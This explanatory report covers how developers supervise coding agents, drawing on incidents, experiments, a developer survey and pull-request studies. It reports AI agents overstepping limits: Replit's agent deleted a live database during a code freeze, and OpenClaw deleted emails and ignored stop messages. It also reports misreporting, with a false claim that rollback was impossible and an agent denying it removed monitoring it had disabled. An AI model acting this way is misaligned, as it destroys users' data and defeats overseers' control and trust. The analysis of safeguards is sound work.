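Suppose the hospital's agent is adding payment deadlines to invoices. It reads a shared file, dates.py, where the function add_days counts calendar days. While the agent is writing the invoice code, the developer changes add_days to count working days because another program needs that. Unaware of the change, the agent finishes its code by calling add_days to add 30 days. Thirty working days are six weeks, so the invoices allow 42 days for payment instead of 30.

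The edits are in different files, so version control reports no conflict. The function still takes a date and a number and returns a date, so the program runs. A test passes if it only checks whether an invoice has a deadline. A stricter test would fail, but the agent might then try to fix the failure by restoring the old version of add_days, which would break the developer's other program.

Guo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SyncMind*, call this state "out of sync": the agent's picture of the project no longer matches the project. To recover, the agent has to work out what caused the mismatch, get the missing update and revise its picture. Several designs can help, but they catch different problems:

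| Design | If the developer renames add_days | If add_days starts counting working days |
|---|---|---|
| Merging both edits automatically | Misses it | Misses it |
| Recompiling the files that depend on dates.py | Catches it | Misses it |
| Telling the agent that dates.py has changed | Catches it if the agent rereads the file | Catches it if the agent rereads the file |
| Giving the user and agent separate copies | Delays the problem until they combine their work | Delays the problem until they combine their work |
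| Testing for the exact deadline after both edits | Catches it | Catches it |

*CodeCRDT* (2025) automatically merges the work of several agents writing at once. This preserves each agent's text but cannot detect whether the pieces work together. *Trellis* (2026) stores a short fingerprint of each file with the compiler's results. When a file's fingerprint changes, Trellis marks the results for that file and the files that depend on it as out of date. Tracking dependencies matters here because the agent is editing the invoice file, and a check on that file alone would find nothing new.

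A change signal also makes it safer to save money by limiting how often agents reread files, a common practice. *Analyzing and Mitigating Cost-Inefficient Behaviors in Coding Agents* (2026) includes a rule that agents should read each file only once unless something else has modified it. This rule is sensible if the harness reports such changes, but otherwise it would keep the agent from discovering the new add_days.

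Noticing the change may still not be enough. *SWE-Touch* (Tan, Meng and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 200 bug-repair tasks. When an agent reached the relevant code, a simulated user made a small edit that conflicted with the repair and sent a message about it. The success rate fell by an average of 7.7 percentage points, with drops ranging from 1.3 points for GPT-5.5 to 16.5 for Qwen3-Coder. Harmless edits made almost no difference, so interruption alone does not explain the drop.

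In one task, the software renamed a record but saved it to the wrong database. The simulated user's edit made the renaming code exit early for every database except the default one. GLM 5.1 corrected the line that saves the record, but that line came after the new exit, so the fix never ran for the other databases. The model had solved the same task when working alone.

In 63.3% of the failures that Tan and colleagues examined, the agent left the user's conflicting code in place. Some of these agents were arguably following instructions, since the messages accompanying the edits often asked them to build on the edit and not question it. But edits without a message also lowered success in all four models tested, by 1 to 9.5 points. In a real project, the agent should usually show the user the conflict and ask, because either the edit or the original request could be wrong.

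### When more control makes the work harder

Every new way to step in can give the user more to read and decide. Six of the 12 participants in Magentic-UI's study saw no need to approve adding an item to a shopping cart. Three disliked having to approve a changed plan after asking for the change themselves. Many found long histories overwhelming. Mozannar and colleagues also warn that editing a plan may take too much effort as the number of steps grows. With CLEO, four designers sometimes chose not to intervene because they had their own work and correcting the agent felt burdensome.

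Working with a person can also make the agent less likely to finish. In Shao and colleagues' simulations, an agent using Claude 3.5 Sonnet completed 99% of travel plans within 30 steps alone, but only 68% with a simulated user. Much of the difficulty came from how the agent handled collaboration. The agents often ignored messages or repeated actions. A version that first decided whether to act, send a message or wait completed 94%, and its finished plans scored higher than those of the agent working alone.

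A weak agent may not be worth steering. When CowPilot used a small Llama model, people took almost half of the steps and succeeded 81% of the time, compared with 89% when they worked alone.

The objection is strongest for controls that users cannot ignore. When an agent has to wait for a user to accept its plan, work stops until the user responds, so this step should be reserved for decisions that justify the delay. Users who don't need a pause button or a diagram of past actions can easily ignore them, which is a good reason to offer both. But users may have to watch the agent to know when to use them. With CowPilot and GPT-4o, people took an average of 1.1 steps per task and the agent took about six, compared with 9.9 steps for people working alone. These counts don't include the time people spent watching the agent.

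## When instructions failed to restrain the agent: a deleted database and a deleted inbox

Users mostly rely on words both to set limits for an agent and to correct it. Two well-known incidents show how both can fail. In July 2025, an agent made by Replit, an online service for building and publishing apps, deleted a live database although its user had forbidden any changes. In February 2026, the assistant OpenClaw deleted emails that its user had asked it only to review, and it carried on after she told it to stop. Both users posted about the events as they happened, so readers can separate what other people can confirm from what only the agent said.

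### The Replit database

Jason Lemkin founded SaaStr, a community for people who run software companies. In July 2025 he spent about nine days building an app for it with Replit's agent. He described what he wanted in conversation, and the agent wrote the code. He declared a code freeze, meaning the agent should change nothing without his permission. According to screenshots that SFist (2025) describes, the agent also had a standing instruction to "always show all proposed changes before implementing".

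On July 18 Lemkin posted that the agent had deleted the app's production database, which held its live data. SaaStr reported losing 1,206 records of executives and at least 1,196 company profiles. Fortune (2025) quotes Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, who confirmed that the agent had "deleted data from the production database" and called this unacceptable.

The agent could do this because Replit apps then used a single database for both development and live data, as Replit acknowledged in an announcement reproduced by the news aggregator PulseAugur. The agent could therefore change live data while building the app. Lemkin's team had assumed that the development and live databases were separate.

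Exactly what Lemkin had told the agent, and how often, is less clear. SaaStr's account mentions eleven warnings in capital letters about the freeze. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database* (2025) also quotes Lemkin on eleven warnings in capitals, but about a different problem, a database of 4,000 fictional people that the agent had created.

The agent's explanation deserves much less trust. When Lemkin questioned it, the agent replied that it had run commands without authorization, that it had "panicked" when database queries came back empty, and that it had "destroyed months of work in seconds". A language model asked to explain an earlier action writes a plausible answer from the conversation so far, and that answer may not match what caused the action. Some accounts nonetheless repeat the panic as the cause. At least one detail, the "months of work",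 looks wrong, because Lemkin had been using Replit for little more than a week.

The agent also wrongly told Lemkin that a rollback, which returns an app to an earlier saved state, was impossible in this case and that it had destroyed every version of the database. By July 19 he had found that the rollback worked. The Stack pointed out that Replit's introductory guide already described rollbacks as covering database changes. According to SaaStr, the agent had no access to Replit's internal documentation, so it may have guessed. A rollback discards all later changes, so a user who believed the agent and spent a week rebuilding would have had to choose between the old data and the new. Lemkin later told Fortune that, knowing what he now knew, he would have challenged the agent's claim.

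On July 20 he tried to impose another freeze. He posted that there was no way to enforce one in apps like Replit, and the agent broke the new freeze seconds later.

Replit responded by giving apps separate development and production databases, which Digital Watch's *Replit revamps data architecture following live database deletion* described as a beta release that July. It also improved rollbacks, gave the agent access to Replit's documentation and added Plan Mode, in which the user can discuss work with the agent without changing any code. SaaStr welcomed most of these changes but doubted that a planning mode would enforce a freeze. A user can stay in Plan Mode throughout the freeze, but the agent then can't do any other building work.

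### The OpenClaw inbox

OpenClaw is an open-source assistant that people can run on their own computers and direct through a chat app. Summer Yue, who directs alignment research at Meta's Superintelligence Labs, ran it on a Mac mini. After it worked well on a small test inbox, she pointed it at her real inbox and asked it to suggest what to archive or delete, adding "don't action until I tell you to".

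Yue's posts, which Willison reproduced on February 23, include a screenshot of what followed. The agent ran commands to trash everything older than February 15 that was not on a list of emails to keep. At 6:00 pm Yue asked what it was doing. At 6:01 she told it not to do that, at 6:02 to stop, and at 6:03 she wrote "STOP OPENCLAW". The agent kept running commands, and she could not halt it from her phone, so she ran to the computer. Çıtak (2026) reports in *Meta head Summer Yue loses 200+ emails to rogue OpenClaw agent* that she lost more than 200 emails.

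The screenshot is good evidence of the commands and of the stop messages that had no effect. The explanation of the cause comes from Yue, who wrote that her real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, a shortening of the conversation, and that the agent lost her original instruction in the process. This is plausible, and a later experiment reproduced the same kind of failure. The agent's comments afterwards add very little. IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'* reports that it apologised and promised that "It won't happen again", but the promise did not remove its ability to delete her mail.

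Neither incident shows how often such failures happen. Both became news because the users had an audience and the circumstances were striking. Fortune (2026) wrote that Yue was the most talked-about person at Meta for one day in February. Nobody counted the sessions in which an agent with the same access obeyed its user, or those in which it deleted something and the user never noticed, so the two deletions could have come from ten thousand sessions or ten million. An experiment can at least measure how often an instruction fails under known conditions.

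### How compaction loses an instruction

The conversation that the harness sends to the model grows with every tool call, but a model can take in only a limited amount of text at once. This limit, called the context window, is measured in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A few hundred emails can fill much of it. When the conversation approaches the limit, the harness has a model summarize it and replaces the original text with the summary, a process called context compaction. From then on, the agent works from the summary and whatever comes after it, so it loses any instruction that the summary leaves out.

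An instruction to wait is easier to lose than a goal, because the prompts that ask for these summaries typically emphasise the goal, the state of the work and the next steps, so that the agent can carry on. A summary can keep "Go through the inbox and find what to delete", omit "Don't act until I tell you to", and still seem complete. The agent can then easily treat a request for suggestions as a request to delete emails.

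Wang, Zhang and colleagues tested a similar situation in *Lost in Context Compaction* (2026). They gave an agent running on gpt-oss-120b, an open model that OpenAI released in 2025, tools to list, read and delete emails. They asked it to suggest deletions and repeated Yue's condition almost word for word. Once the conversation passed 100,000 tokens, the harness compacted it, and a scripted message told the agent to continue but did not authorize any deletions.

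The agent deleted nothing before compaction in any of the 100 sessions, but afterwards it deleted emails without approval in 30 of them. It did so in 28 of the 75 sessions where the summary omitted the condition (37%) and in 2 of the 25 where the summary kept it (8%). This strongly supports Yue's explanation as a mechanism, although it can't prove that the same thing happened in her inbox. The rates are also rough, because the sessions came from 20 random starting points, each with five versions of the message telling the agent to continue.

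When the researchers restated the condition in the first message after compaction, the agent still deleted emails in 13 of 100 sessions. Losing the instruction therefore explains much of the problem, but not all of it. A stronger model would probably do better.

Wang and colleagues also tested other limits, such as instructions to keep information private or to follow a certain procedure. They inserted these into long records of chats, agent sessions and web research, then checked whether summaries of those records still contained them. On average, the summaries kept only 17% of the instructions. That figure may be too low, because the chat records consisted of about 128 separate conversations joined together, and a summary of so much unrelated material has to leave out a lot. But even the best summarizer kept only 28.6% of 126 real constraints from software projects.

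Users could make an instruction slightly more likely to survive summarization, but not enough to make it safe to rely on the summary. In the agent sessions, labelling an instruction as important raised its survival rate from 24% to 38% with the best open-model summarizer. Repeating an instruction or giving it late in the conversation also helped.

A change in the harness worked much better. Wang and colleagues had a small model read only the user's messages, copy out any lasting limits, and attach the list to the summary. Over 90% of the limits survived. To test behaviour, they gave a model questions with two possible answers, one of which respected the limit. The model chose that answer about 54% of the time with the ordinary summary, little better than guessing, and 93% to 96% of the time with the list.

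Developers may not notice the problem if they judge compaction by whether the agent still finishes its tasks. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) found that forcing compaction barely changed the task scores of models with very large context windows. But in real sessions from SWE-chat, the paper found that compaction dropped instructions about how to work or what to leave alone six times as often as descriptions of what to build. Benchmark tasks usually state what to build and check whether the agent built it. They rarely include instructions that a user adds midway, such as not to touch a certain folder.

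Compaction is a less convincing explanation for the Replit incident. It may have played a part, since Lemkin's sessions were long, but he kept repeating the freeze instruction, and the agent violated it again on July 20 within seconds of his complaint.

### Limits in words and limits in access

An instruction restrains an agent only if the model receives it, interprets it correctly and gives it enough weight.

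Access rights, unlike instructions, do not depend on the agent's compliance. Suppose an agent requests a command that deletes a table of executives. If the freeze exists only in the conversation, the harness passes the command to the database, which deletes the table if the agent's account has permission to do so. If the account can only read, the database returns an error and the table stays, whether the agent lost the instruction, misread it or could still see it. The hospital's developer could tell the agent to leave payroll alone, or could run it under an account that cannot write to payroll's files.

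Replit's current documentation describes a limit of this kind. The agent can read a read-only copy of the production database but cannot modify the database itself. This would have prevented Lemkin's loss even if the agent had ignored every warning. The separation isn't complete, because changes to the structure of the development database, such as deleting a column, reach the production database when the user publishes the app. Replit flags changes that could remove data and applies them only after the user approves, but a user who overlooks a question about a renamed column can still lose the data in it.

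Access rights are also cruder than instructions. Yue probably wanted to delete some of her email eventually, and a read-only account would have stopped the agent from deleting anything even after she agreed. She could have given the agent read access for the review and then deleted the emails herself, or the harness could have required her approval for every deletion. Such a rule, like an ask rule in Claude Code, still applies after compaction and lets the agent delete the emails once she approves. But someone has to set these limits correctly, and Lemkin's agent had wider access than he knew.

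Instructions can also fail when an agent applies them too broadly. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports that on October 20, 2026, OpenAI described two cases in which agents had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring. One agent suppressed security alerts because it had earlier been told not to send messages during a different task. Another removed a monitoring component while converting a program to match an example, then falsely told its user that it had not. OpenAI suggested that this could be "benign" over-persistence but acknowledged that it had no satisfying explanation. Whatever the cause, monitoring is more dependable when the agent it monitors has no access rights to change it.

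### Telling an agent to stop

Yue's messages failed for a similar reason. A stop message works only if the harness delivers it and the model reads it and then stops requesting tool calls. If the harness holds new messages until the current command finishes, as Claude Code does, the wait can be long. A comment in Yue's screenshot mentions looping until everything old is gone. If a single command contains such a loop, the computer keeps deleting without further input from the model, so even an obedient model could not stop it. This may have contributed to the delay, but it is probably not the whole explanation, because the agent also issued new commands after her messages.

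Ending the process stops the agent whatever text the model produces, because the operating system shuts down the program. The Escape key in Claude Code also acts on the harness, not the model. Yue's chat window looked like a way to control the agent, but she had to go to another room to stop it. A phone could offer the same control if the harness recognised a reserved command and halted the agent without first passing the words to the model.

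Ending the process may not cancel a request that has already reached a remote service, and it does not restore anything. If an agent works through an online account, the user can also stop it by revoking its access to that account, often from any device. This works even when the user cannot tell which of several running programs is doing the damage.

### What would have prevented the harm

| Control | Replit database | OpenClaw inbox |
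|---|---|---|
| Narrower access | Would have prevented it | Would have prevented it, since a review needs only read access |
| Separate test copy | Would have protected the live data | Would have helped only with a copy as large as the real inbox |
| Approval of deletions | Would probably have prevented it | Would probably have prevented it |
| Undo | Did reduce the harm, because the rollback worked | Could have reduced the harm if the emails were still in the trash |
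| Working stop control | Would probably not have helped | Would have saved the emails deleted after the first stop message |

Limiting the agent's access is the strongest of these controls, because in both cases the agent could have done its assigned work without permission to delete live data. It also requires no attention from the user while the agent runs.

A stop control would probably have come too late for Lemkin. In one post, he wondered whether Replit had deleted the database "between my last session and now", which suggests he discovered the loss only afterward. Yue was watching within minutes, so a working control would have saved some of her mail, though not the messages already deleted.

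Yue had tested the assistant on a separate inbox. It followed her instruction there, presumably because the inbox was too small to trigger compaction. If she had tested it on a full-sized copy of her real inbox, it might have deleted the copied emails instead, and she would have learned about the problem without losing any real ones.

Requiring approval for deletions would have had an unusual advantage in both incidents because neither user expected any. People are poor at catching dangerous commands in a stream of routine prompts, as Anthropic's experiment with professional testers showed, but a single unexpected request to delete something would have given the user good reason to look closely. The agent would also have had to wait if the user was away. Once Yue had agreed to a clean-up, hundreds of separate prompts would have been much less useful, and one list of emails would have been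 easier to review carefully before approving.

Undo helps only if users know what it covers. According to Replit's documentation, a rollback does not change any database by default. The user has to select an extra option to include the development database, and restoring the production database is a separate procedure. Someone who rolls back in a hurry could therefore recover the code but not the data.

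The agent must also be unable to delete the backups needed for recovery. In April 2026, a founder posting as lifeof_jer reported in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that a coding agent had deleted a company's production database and all its volume-level backups in nine seconds, with a single request to the hosting provider. Backups under a separate account that the agent could not use would have survived.

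## What developers check: a survey of 203 developers and records of agents' pull requests

Replit's agent damaged Jason Lemkin's database by running a command, so reading all the code it wrote for the app would not have prevented the damage. Developers can check the code an agent has produced, which is called code review, or check what it is about to do, which is called action approval. Wu and colleagues asked 203 developers about both. Records from GitHub, a site where programmers store and review code, provide evidence about what happens to agents' code once it is finished.

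### Code review and action approval

Suppose the hospital's agent is investigating the failing invoice-date test. The developer approves its request to run a command that uploads a sample of billing records, including patients' names, to a public website for comparing text files. The agent then finds the wrong date and changes two lines of code. The diff, which lists the lines added and removed, contains only those two lines, so a careful reviewer would find nothing wrong even though the records had been uploaded.

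Action approval can miss problems too. The edit to payroll's library version, for example, shows up in the diff but may never trigger a permission prompt. Reviewing a diff and approving an action also take different skills, because a reviewer can reread the diff at leisure, while someone facing a prompt has to predict mid-task what a command will do.

### How the survey found its 203 developers

In August and September 2026, Wu and colleagues recruited people who currently use coding agents. They advertised on social media, mainly LinkedIn, and on Prolific, a site that pays people to take part in research. They received 583 submissions and removed 122 after basic checks, including duplicates, unfinished surveys and five whose senders identified themselves as bots. They then removed 251 social-media responses completed in under 13 minutes, because the survey should have taken 20 to 30. Finally,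 they read the suspicious cases by hand and removed seven more, including one with an answer that began "A strong survey response would be:".

The time limit excluded two-thirds of the social-media responses that had passed the basic checks, probably including some honest ones from fast readers. But it excluded nobody from Prolific, and the main results had the same direction in both groups.

A bigger limitation is that the developers reported their own habits. Those who approve commands without thinking may not remember doing so, and few people like to call themselves careless. Wu and colleagues also didn't ask which actions respondents had approved in advance. Someone who has turned off prompts for web access could reasonably answer that they never approve it carelessly, or that they always do.

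### Careful reviewers who approve without looking

The survey asked how often respondents approved seven kinds of action without close review. The share who did so often or very often ranged from 21% for reading passwords and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet or connected tools, and 64% did so often or very often for at least one kind. This is sometimes reasonable, since a familiar command may not need close review.

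Of the 105 developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved at least one kind of action without close review, compared with 67% of the other 97. The gap could easily be due to chance, but the sample is too small to rule out a real difference. If 67% is right for the other developers, the share for careful reviewers could be anywhere from about 45% to 74%, given the survey's margin of error. Managers can't safely assume that someone who reads code closely also reads permission prompts closely.

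Developers who inspected diffs reported less often approving four kinds of action without reading them, including destructive commands and access to customer data. They may simply be more thorough in general. Wu and colleagues tested 76 combinations of review habit and action, and only six showed a clear relationship.

Respondents who had heard about the dangers of agents were more likely to skip close review. Of the 147 who had heard of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved at least one kind of action without close review, compared with 43% of the 46 who had heard of none. The difference remained after Wu and colleagues controlled for how often and how long respondents had used agents.

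Developers who approve many actions unread are more likely to see one go wrong, so the approvals may have come before the incidents. Some people also tick more boxes in any survey, which would raise both figures. The link therefore doesn't show that hearing about incidents makes people careless. The 65 respondents whose systems could cause physical, medical or operational harm if they failed also approved six of the seven kinds of action unread more often than other developers. If their answers are accurate, this is worrying, because they have the most reason to check.

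### Differences between developers and between activities

Respondents rated how much autonomy they gave agents in 11 activities, from 1 (close supervision) to 5 (independent work). For testing, 53% chose 4 or 5, compared with 34% for planning. In Wu and colleagues' statistical model, differences between developers explained 27.6% of the variation in ratings, because some people gave higher ratings than others across activities. Average differences between activities explained only 2.1%.

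Much of the activity's effect may lie in the remaining 70.3% of the variation. Suppose one developer gives the agent a 5 for testing and a 2 for planning, and a colleague does the reverse. Each developer averages 3.5, and so does each activity, so neither explains any of the variation. Yet both developers are choosing a level to suit the activity, and they disagree only about which activity is safe to delegate.

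The remainder also includes anything else that affected a particular rating, such as the project someone had in mind, and inconsistency, such as choosing 3 when they might have chosen 4 on another day. Wu and colleagues cannot separate these influences because each person rated each activity only once. Some of the 27.6% may reflect how people use rating scales rather than how they use agents.

Developers who granted agents more autonomy did not appear to compensate by checking actions more closely. In 48 of 77 combinations of activity and action, those who granted more autonomy also approved actions without close review more often. Wu and colleagues recommend that teams agree on permissions instead of leaving them to individual habit, which is sensible because colleagues who share a codebase may have very different habits.

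### When developers step in

Developers more often reported stepping in because the agent was getting the task wrong than because it was about to do something dangerous. The most common reasons were that it had misunderstood the task or headed in the wrong direction (65%), chosen a wrong or overcomplicated approach (54%), or changed more than they had asked (51%). Only 34% had stepped in because it was about to run a risky command. These are shares of developers, not of interruptions, and risky commands may come up less often than the other problems.

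Danger mattered more when respondents said where agents should pause and check in. In the survey, 65% wanted a check-in before changes to critical, live or security-sensitive code, and 57% wanted one when instructions were ambiguous. The agents in Ji and colleagues' DevOps tests responded to vagueness but not to danger, so they fit the second preference better than the first.

Developers' preferences also matched the problems they reported. Of those who had stepped in because of a misunderstanding, 66% wanted the agent to check in when instructions were ambiguous, compared with 40% of the rest. These developers would probably accept more questions from an agent than colleagues who mainly worry about cost or delay.

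### Less work, but harder work

Most respondents (83%) said agents had reduced their workload, but 63% rated at least five of ten supervision activities as very or extremely mentally demanding. Half of all respondents reported both.

If the two answers were unrelated, about 52% of people would report both, so the overlap is roughly what chance would produce. Developers who find supervision draining therefore seem about as likely as anyone else to feel that agents save them work. An agent can save work on a task and still be draining to supervise, for instance when an afternoon of writing code becomes half an hour of concentrated reading. More than half found it very or extremely demanding to make sense of code that wasn't their own (59%), to keep up with changes spread over several files, sessions or agents (58%), and to work without knowing whether the result was right and complete (57%).

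Half of the respondents agreed that they sometimes approved code they did not fully understand because rewriting it would take too long, and 69% thought that line-by-line review could not keep up with the amount of code agents produce.

### Supervision as a cycle

A survey can show which parts of supervision people find hard, but not how they fit together in a working day. Park, Arvi and colleagues (2026), in *The Work Behind Delegation*, watched 19 experienced developers work with agents on their own projects for about 40 minutes each. The developers then drew diagrams of how they supervise. From these, the researchers identified seven stages:

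| Stage | What the developer does |
|---|---|
| Plan | Sets the goal, limits and approach, often over several drafts |
| Monitor | Watches the agent's reasoning, commands and changes |
| Wait | Leaves the agent running and does something else |
| Review | Checks the finished work against what they wanted |
| Teach | Sends the agent a correction |
| Manual fix | Makes the correction by hand |
| Update assets | Records lessons in instruction files or other lasting material |

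Developers repeat these stages. After a correction, the agent resumes, and the developer monitors or waits again before another review. The framework adapts an older one by Sheridan, who also helped create the ten-level automation scale. In Sheridan's version, a supervisor makes a plan and translates it into commands for a machine. Coding agents accept ordinary language, so the plan usually serves as the first instruction.

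None of the seven stages is for approving actions. Park and colleagues treat watching commands as part of monitoring, and developers can wait instead of monitoring. This fits the survey's finding that developers who pay attention to code may not pay attention to actions, but the evidence is weak because some participants may have turned off permission prompts before the session. The researchers also showed participants Sheridan's framework before asking for diagrams, which may have influenced how participants divided up their work.

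Park and colleagues then applied the framework to 102 discussions on Reddit. Many developers tried to reduce later checking by planning in more detail. One described writing a "change contract" that listed the files the agent could change, the expected behaviour and what the agent must not touch. At the hospital, the list of allowed files would be the most useful part. A developer who had never thought of payroll could not forbid changes to it, but a list of only billing's files would exclude payroll anyway. The reviewer could then spot a changed payroll file without knowing anything about night shifts.

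Others had a second agent review the first one's work, or turned repeated corrections into automatic checks. One developer, tired of writing the same review comments, built a program to find those faults before the code was saved to the project's history. These methods are probably less common than they appear on Reddit, because the researchers selected the threads with the most discussion of supervision. Only 12% of Wu and colleagues' respondents relied on another AI tool to review agents' code.

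### What happens to agents' pull requests

To add code to a shared project, a developer or agent usually opens a pull request, and someone decides whether to merge it. *AIDev* (Li, Zhang and Hassan, 2026) contains 932,791 pull requests by five coding agents, dating up to August 1, 2025. Many researchers use a subset of 33,596 from projects with more than 100 stars, which are GitHub's equivalent of bookmarks. The agents of late 2026 are much more capable, so these records are better evidence of how people handle agents' code than of how good that code is now.

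In *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?*, Ehsani, Al Mujahid and colleagues (2026) found that project members had merged 71% of the pull requests in this subset. That figure is high largely because of OpenAI's Codex, which wrote 65% of the pull requests and had a merge rate of 83%. The other four agents together had a rate of about 51%, and Copilot's was the lowest, at 43%. The products may not be comparable, because one that opens a pull request only after its user has approved the result would have a higher merge rate than one that opens it at the start, even if their code were equally good. The merge rate was also higher for changes to documentation (84%) than for bug fixes (64%) or attempts to make software faster (55%).

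Many rejections had little to do with the code. Ehsani and colleagues examined 600 rejected pull requests, 38 of which were no longer accessible. In 228 cases (38%), nobody had meaningfully engaged with the pull request before it closed. Another 142 (23%) duplicated existing work, and 99 (17%) failed automated builds or tests. Reviewers rejected only 19 because the code was technically incorrect or solved the wrong problem.

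Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues (2026), in *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?*, reached a similar conclusion from a separate sample of 353 rejections. They attributed 35.7% of the rejections to the agent and 31.2% to causes such as duplication or inactivity, and found no visible reason for the other 33.1%. *Why Agentic-PRs Get Rejected* (2026), which also included some pull requests by people, found no clear feedback from reviewers in 67.9% of 654 rejections. Some reviewers who did explain their rejections cited distrust of AI-generated code.

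A merge is equally hard to interpret. In Peralta and colleagues' sample of 364 merged pull requests, reviewers had visibly improved 15.4%, half by requesting changes and half by adding their own. The researchers found no sign of either in 79.1%. The record would look the same whether someone had read that code carefully and found nothing to correct or had merged it unread.

### How many have a human reviewer

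Estimates of how often people review agents' pull requests vary widely. Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, found no recorded review for 61% of the 33,596 pull requests in a subset of the AIDev dataset. AI tools alone reviewed most of the rest, so people took part in reviewing about 16% of the total.

These results depend on the choice of projects. In projects where Duma and colleagues also had pull requests written by people, a person had reviewed about 30% of the agents' pull requests and 31% of the human ones. Low review rates were apparently normal in those projects, whoever had written the code. But about 26% of people's comments on agents' pull requests were instructions to an AI tool, such as "fix" or "rebase", compared with under 2% on human ones.

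All these rates may be too low, because Duma and colleagues appear to have missed people who clicked "approve" without writing anything in the discussion. Their total of 39,122 comments is exactly the number of general discussion comments in AIDev, which stores formal verdicts and comments on specific lines separately.

Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, found much more review in newer data from 2,860 projects. In mid-2025, over half of the agents' merged pull requests had no human review. By February 2026 that share had fallen to about 12%, slightly below the share for people's pull requests.

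*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found that human review had declined in open-source AI research projects. The decline was smaller among a fixed group of active projects, so part of the overall decline probably came from changes in which projects were most active.

Amplifying's *Autonomy* (2026), an index of agents' public activity on GitHub, gives more recent figures. They are only a rough guide, because the main one is based on 268 pull requests and the index is still changing. The rate of human review varies greatly with which projects are counted. For Devin, it was 32% in projects that belonged to an organisation or had at least ten stars, but 13% across all projects. For Cursor, the rates were 71% and 40%.

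| Source | Pull requests counted | Who counts as a reviewer | Share reviewed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duma and colleagues | Agents' pull requests up to August 2025, merged or not | Anyone who commented | About 16% |
| Agarwal and colleagues | Agents' merged pull requests, February 2026 | Any person, including the one who started the agent | About 88% |
| *Comprehension Audits* | Merged pull requests by people and agents in active AI research projects | A person other than the author | 40% (median) |
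| Amplifying | Agents' merged pull requests, July–August 2026 | A person other than the author | 45.5% |

Much of the disagreement is about whether the developer who started the agent counts as an independent reviewer. Agarwal and colleagues report that this person was the only one to examine 40.1% of agents' pull requests. Agents' code receives more independent review than human code if these checks are included, but less if they are treated as authors checking their own work. The choice of GitHub account can decide this by accident, because the developer looks like an independent reviewer when the agent has its own account and like the author when the agent uses the developer's account.

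For catching mistakes, it is better to treat such a person as the author. They know what they asked for, so they can readily notice if the agent did something else. But they are likely to miss whatever they overlooked in the request. The hospital's developer, who forgot about payroll when writing the request, could easily forget it again when reading the diff.

AI review does not clearly make up for a lack of human review. *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality* (2026) found that projects merged 45% of agents' pull requests reviewed only by AI tools and 68% of those reviewed only by people. It also described much of the automated feedback as noise. The lower merge rate doesn't prove that AI review does harm, because people may choose to review the more promising pull requests.

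### Whether reviewers relax over time

Even regular human review could become less careful with repetition, as Anthropic's experiment with testers suggested for permission prompts. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten of the agents' pull requests in AIDev. Across 11,429 reviews, the share approving the code rose from 27.9% in the earliest tenth of people's reviews to 42.4% in the latest tenth, while comments on specific lines fell from 1.01 to 0.79 per review.

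Yu and colleagues think habituation is the most likely cause. Their view has good support, because approval of people's pull requests in the same projects fell over the same months, so reviewers had not become more lenient in general. But the fall in comments is weaker evidence than they suggest. Code that deserves approval needs fewer comments, so comments would also fall if agents had improved or if users had learned to give them more suitable tasks. Yu and colleagues did not measure the code's quality, so they could not tell justified trust from carelessness. A later study could check how often quickly approved code turned out to contain faults.

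### Who answers for the code

Projects can make someone responsible for agents' code without specifying how much review is enough. The Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, has one of the clearest rules. Its maintainers agreed on guidance for AI tools at a 2025 summit, according to the December 2025 patch that introduced it. Anyone who submits code to the kernel must add a "Signed-off-by" line with their name to certify that they have the right to contribute the code under the project's licence. *AI Coding Assistants*, in the kernel's documentation, forbids agents to add this line because only a human can legally certify this. The person who submits the code must review everything the AI wrote, check that it complies with the licence and take "full responsibility for the contribution".

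The kernel project has been less consistent about labelling AI-written code. It first asked contributors to add an "Assisted-by" line naming the agent and model. In July 2026 the developer Jeff Layton proposed dropping the requirement, arguing that not everyone followed it, that it gave AI companies free advertising and that nobody knew what the information was for. Pinchart (2026) replied on the mailing list that the project still asked contributors, in another document, to disclose such tools. A patch by Brauner (2026) shortened the label to "Assisted-by: LLM", and someone in the discussion around it mentioned a maintainer who removed the labels before accepting code. By November, the published guidance no longer had a section on labels, but the rule on responsibility was unchanged.

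That rule works without labels because it applies to the submitter no matter how the code was written. Missing labels are a bigger problem for researchers, who can only count agents' contributions that leave a visible sign.

Making people responsible for code doesn't ensure they understand it. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 46% of developers worried about being responsible for code they did not fully understand or that no longer felt like their own. The kernel's guidance reduces this risk for bug fixes by requiring the AI tool to try to reproduce any nontrivial bug, test its fix and state what it could not test. It also forbids the tool from sending anything itself, so a person has to look at the result before other developers spend time on it.

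The signature covers only the submitted code. If an agent uploaded private files while writing a patch, neither the signature nor a review of the patch would reveal it. A record of the agent's actions might, but only 20% of the surveyed developers said they logged or audited those actions.

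## What supervision costs in time and skill: METR's trials and a study of learning

Delegating a task to an agent saves time only if instructing the agent, reviewing its code and correcting its mistakes take less time in total than doing the task by hand. People can badly misjudge whether delegation saves time. In a 2025 trial by the research organisation METR, developers believed that AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down. Newer tools have made the slowdown finding out of date, but the misjudgment is still a reason to be careful with developers' own estimates.

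### METR's 2025 trial

For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), Becker, Rush and colleagues recruited 16 developers to work on open-source projects they knew well. The developers had contributed to their projects for an average of five years, and the projects averaged over a million lines of code. Each developer listed real tasks, such as fixing bugs, and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether the developer could use AI for that task. When AI was allowed, developers could use any AI tools they liked, or none. Most used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

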